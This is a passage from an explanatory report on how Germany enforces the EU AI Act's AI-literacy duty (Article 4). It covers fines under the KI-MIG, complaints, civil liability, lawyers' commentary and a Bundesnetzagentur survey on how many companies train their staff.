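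German authorities can impose a fine only where a statute provides for one. For the AI Act, section 15 of the KI-MIG and Article 99(3) to (5) of the Act provide for fines. Sections 16 and 17 of the KI-MIG set out the procedure for the Article 99 fines and which authorities impose them.

| Legal basis | Breaches | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Section 15 KI-MIG | Not giving authorities information or access (Article 21); not assessing the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27); certification bodies not reporting what they must (Article 45); not explaining a decision to the person affected (Article 86) | €50,000 |
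| Article 99(3) | Prohibited AI practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Article 99(4) | Duties for high-risk systems; transparency duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 99(5) | Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

Where the table gives two limits, the higher one applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which it is the lower one.

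Article 4 does not appear in these provisions. Section 15 covers only high-risk AI, so a firm that uses only an ordinary chatbot could not commit any of those breaches.

The gap existed before Article 4 was softened. In March 2026, four lawyers from the firm Gleiss Lutz pointed out that neither the AI Act nor the German government's draft law explicitly penalised a breach of Article 4 (Ruttloff, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Compliance durch KI-Kompetenz*). The final section 15 refers to the original June 2024 version of the AI Act, which still required organisations to aim for a "sufficient" level of literacy.

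In its 2025 Q&A, the Commission had told companies to expect something stricter, saying that national authorities "could impose penalties and other enforcement measures" for infringements of Article 4 under national law. Penalties had to be proportionate, and were more likely if there was proof that a lack of training had caused an incident. The Q&A described what member states could do, and Germany chose not to create a specific fine. Article 99(1) requires member states to have effective penalties or other measures for infringements of the Act, which can include warnings and other non-monetary measures. It is debatable whether Germany's general supervisory powers are enough for Article 4.

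The Commission has given two start dates for enforcement, 2 and 3 August 2026, but they no longer matter much in Germany because the Bundesnetzagentur received its powers a few days before both. The Commission was also asked whether authorities could later penalise breaches dating back to February 2025. It answered only that the Act's prohibitions had applied since then, which left the question open for Article 4.

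Section 17 exempts public bodies from fines under all of these provisions. Simmons & Simmons question whether EU law allows this, because the AI Act lets member states decide "to what extent" they fine public bodies, which may not include exempting them entirely.

Poor training could lead directly to a fine in one case. Article 99(4) sets fines for breaches of Article 26, which requires trained people to oversee high-risk systems. From December 2027, the hypothetical firm with 40 employees could therefore be fined if it let untrained recruiters supervise its ranking software. This fine would not apply to the firm's chatbot.

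### What can happen without a fine

Section 11 of the KI-MIG gives the authorities the powers in the EU's general market surveillance regulation, including the powers to inspect premises, demand documents and require a company to end a breach. The Bundesnetzagentur could probably order an employer that offers no training to introduce some, and German authorities can usually enforce an order with penalty payments. But these powers were designed for unsafe or non-compliant products, and it is not clear how well they suit a duty to train people. The courts have had little time to consider this since July 2026.

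A complaint could lead to a check. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with reason to believe that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Ruttloff and colleagues argue that this includes breaches of Article 4 and that complainants need not be personally affected. Section 8 of the KI-MIG makes the Bundesnetzagentur the central complaints office, which forwards complaints to BaFin or another authority if necessary. Authorities take complaints into account when deciding whom to check, so even an unproven one can bring a company to their attention. According to Simmons & Simmons, the new law also extends whistleblower protection to reports of AI Act breaches. This should help an employee who reports that their employer offers no training.

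### How missing training can lead to other fines

Ruttloff and colleagues think the greater risk is that employers will break other rules that do carry fines, because employees who know little about AI may not notice that a system is high-risk or prohibited.

For example, the AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work. If a sales manager buys software that rates how enthusiastic employees look in video calls because nobody has told managers about the ban, the company could face a fine under Article 99(3). It would also struggle to argue that it was not at fault, since basic training might have prevented the purchase. Ruttloff and colleagues add that managers may have breached their own duty of supervision under German law if the cause was poor organisation or delegation.

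The lawyers wrote this before the EU amended Article 4, but they expected a softer duty and argued that training would remain part of ordinary compliance. That still seems right, because the fine in the example does not depend on the wording of Article 4. The postponement of the high-risk rules matters more. Until those rules apply, the main risks of this kind are prohibited practices and a lack of transparency, such as failing to tell people they are talking to a chatbot.

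Good training might also reduce a fine. German courts have treated an effective compliance system as a reason to reduce fines, but the KI-MIG excludes the provisions they relied on. Simmons & Simmons say it is unclear how the case law will apply. However, Article 99 of the AI Act tells authorities to consider an operator's organisational measures and whether it acted negligently, so a company could still cite a sensible training programme in its favour.

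### Damages and the duty of care

In both the 2025 paper and the current guidance page, the Bundesnetzagentur warns that insufficient AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm. The agency does not cite a law or judgment for this. When asked at the June 2025 meeting who is responsible for mistakes made with AI, it answered that liability was a matter of civil law and separate from regulation. The civil courts therefore decide when a lack of AI literacy breaches that duty.

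Ruttloff and colleagues name two possible grounds for a claim, both in section 823 of the German Civil Code. For example, a heating company's employee who has never learned to check chatbot-written texts might send a customer instructions with an error that causes a fire. The customer could claim that the company negligently damaged their property. This is the simpler route, because the court would ask what a careful company would have done, regardless of what Article 4 says.

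The customer could also claim that the company had broken a law meant to protect people like them. They would have to prove the breach, and the court would have to accept that Article 4 is such a law. Ruttloff and colleagues consider it unsettled whether Article 4 is such a law and whether it protects people outside the organisation at all.

The Commission also expected private claims under Article 4, but added that the AI Act does not create a right to compensation, which has to come from national law.

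The amendment makes the second route harder. Article 4 no longer sets a level of literacy, so the employee's ignorance would not be enough to prove a breach. The customer would have to show that the company had failed to take suitable measures. The agency's warning still refers to a lack of literacy, although "a lack of suitable measures" would now be more accurate.

Companies that make AI products have another reason to keep the records the agency recommends. In claims over manufacturing and design faults, German courts require the manufacturer to show that it was not at fault, and Ruttloff and colleagues expect the same principle to apply to AI systems. New EU product liability rules expressly cover software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026, and under them a breach of the AI Act can lead a court to presume that a product was defective. A breach of the Act's technical requirements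 is a more likely basis for this presumption than a breach of Article 4, which concerns what people know rather than how a product works.

### Is Article 4 more than an appeal?

Because breaching Article 4 carries no direct penalty, some lawyers regard it as little more than an appeal to organisations. Ruttloff and colleagues adopt this description from a legal commentary by Wendehorst. They also cite the opposite view of Rappenglück and Vonthien, who read the requirement to "take measures" as an instruction to act.

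Rappenglück and Vonthien have the better argument, and the amendment has strengthened it. The new text still says that organisations "shall take measures" and calls this an obligation three times. The duty remains mandatory, although the lack of a fine makes it harder to enforce.

The two sides also disagree less than the word "appeal" suggests. According to Ruttloff and colleagues, Wendehorst and the two critics all classify Article 4 as a law that protects others, so they agree that a breach could support a claim for damages.

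### How lawyers and associations used the guidance

Ruttloff and colleagues cite the 2025 paper in twelve footnotes, all in the part of their article on putting the duty into practice. They use it, for example, to show that companies need neither certificates nor an AI officer, and to support their advice on listing AI systems, recording measures and repeating training. In the part on penalties and liability, they rely on other legal literature instead.

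*KI-Kompetenzanforderungen nach Art. 4 AI Act* (Block, Görlich and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for small and medium-sized companies, recommends the agency's paper as orientation, alongside the Commission's Q&A and repository. It also cites the agency's paper, together with four legal works, for the statement that ignoring Article 4 can matter for liability. The legal works are better evidence for this than the agency's paper, which is weak support because the agency gave no legal basis and called its own notes non-binding.

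The agency says only that an AI officer is not required. Block and colleagues strongly recommend one for companies above a certain size, but do not specify the size. Ruttloff and colleagues see advantages in having one, but warn that a data protection officer who takes on the role may have a conflict of interest. They also suggest that employees should complete training before being allowed to use an AI tool.

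Block and colleagues propose a much more elaborate needs analysis than the agency's. A company would record the skills of all its employees, partly by observing them at work, and then compare the results with six areas of organisational competence. This might suit a company that develops AI, but a firm with ten employees and one chatbot would do better with the agency's short list of questions.

The paper also reached companies through their associations. IVD Süd, a property industry association, has a copy on its website. Many firms in that industry are too small to have a legal department. In September 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) presented Article 4 and the AI Service Desk in a webinar of the Bavarian chambers of industry and commerce. These channels helped spread the guidance, but it is unclear from them whether companies found it useful.

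Press coverage of the AI Service Desk did not assess the quality of the guidance either. Heise online's report on the launch briefly mentioned the literacy duty and the free courses, and otherwise described the service and quoted the minister's hopes for it.

The two legal publications do not criticise the agency's advice. This is not very surprising, because the 2025 paper left most decisions to companies, so lawyers had little to dispute.

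### Reactions to the law

People had stronger opinions about Article 4 itself than about the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance on it. In the debate over the Digital Omnibus, for instance, telecoms associations and consumer advocates argued about the article, not the guidance.

The learning platform KI-Campus welcomed the decision to keep Article 4 in the final amendment and called the new version a pragmatic recalibration (*EU AI Act*, 2026). The platform, which the Bundesnetzagentur calls AI Campus, offers some of the free courses on the guidance page, so it has an interest in companies continuing to train people. The law firm SZA's newsletter *KI-Omnibus* (2026) simply listed the change among the ways the EU had reduced the Act's requirements.

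Opinions on the KI-MIG mostly concerned how Germany had organised supervision. In a statement to the Bundestag in March 2026, Kilian (2026) supported concentrating supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur, because several authorities would otherwise have to build up the same expertise, and approved of the exception for BaFin. Simmons & Simmons were more critical, noting that the law expressly guarantees complete independence only to a special chamber of the Bundesnetzagentur for sensitive AI systems, such as those used in law enforcement.

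### How many companies offered training

The Bundesnetzagentur's statement that four in ten companies using AI offered literacy measures comes from its *KI in Unternehmen* (2025). A survey institute interviewed 808 companies by telephone between 14 October and 6 December 2024 and weighted the answers by industry and company size. The survey left out finance and public administration.

The question about training went to companies that used AI or planned to do so in the next few months, a slightly wider group than the agency's June 2025 slide suggested. Of these companies, 28% offered training measures to all the employees concerned, 15% to some and 57% to none. The "four in ten" therefore includes companies that offered training to only some of the employees who needed it.

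| Number of employees | Measures for all concerned | Measures for some |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Almost a third | 9% |
| 10–49 | 17% | 27% |
| 50–249 | 14% | 44% |
| 250 or more | Almost a third | 46% |

Very small companies were about as likely as large ones to train everyone concerned, perhaps because this might mean only two or three people. More than half of the companies in knowledge-intensive services offered some kind of measure, compared with only about 3% in construction. These figures are less certain than the overall result because they come from smaller groups within the sample.

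A third of the companies already using AI said that most or nearly all of their employees still had difficulty with it. Among companies that used AI or could imagine doing so, 76% said that information and training would help them use it, or use it more, and 78% wanted to hear about other companies' experiences.

The interviews ended about two months before Article 4 began to apply and half a year before the agency published its paper, so they cannot measure the effect of either. A later survey with the same questions could show whether more companies now train their staff, but it would be hard to tell how much of any increase the guidance caused, because AI use has also grown.
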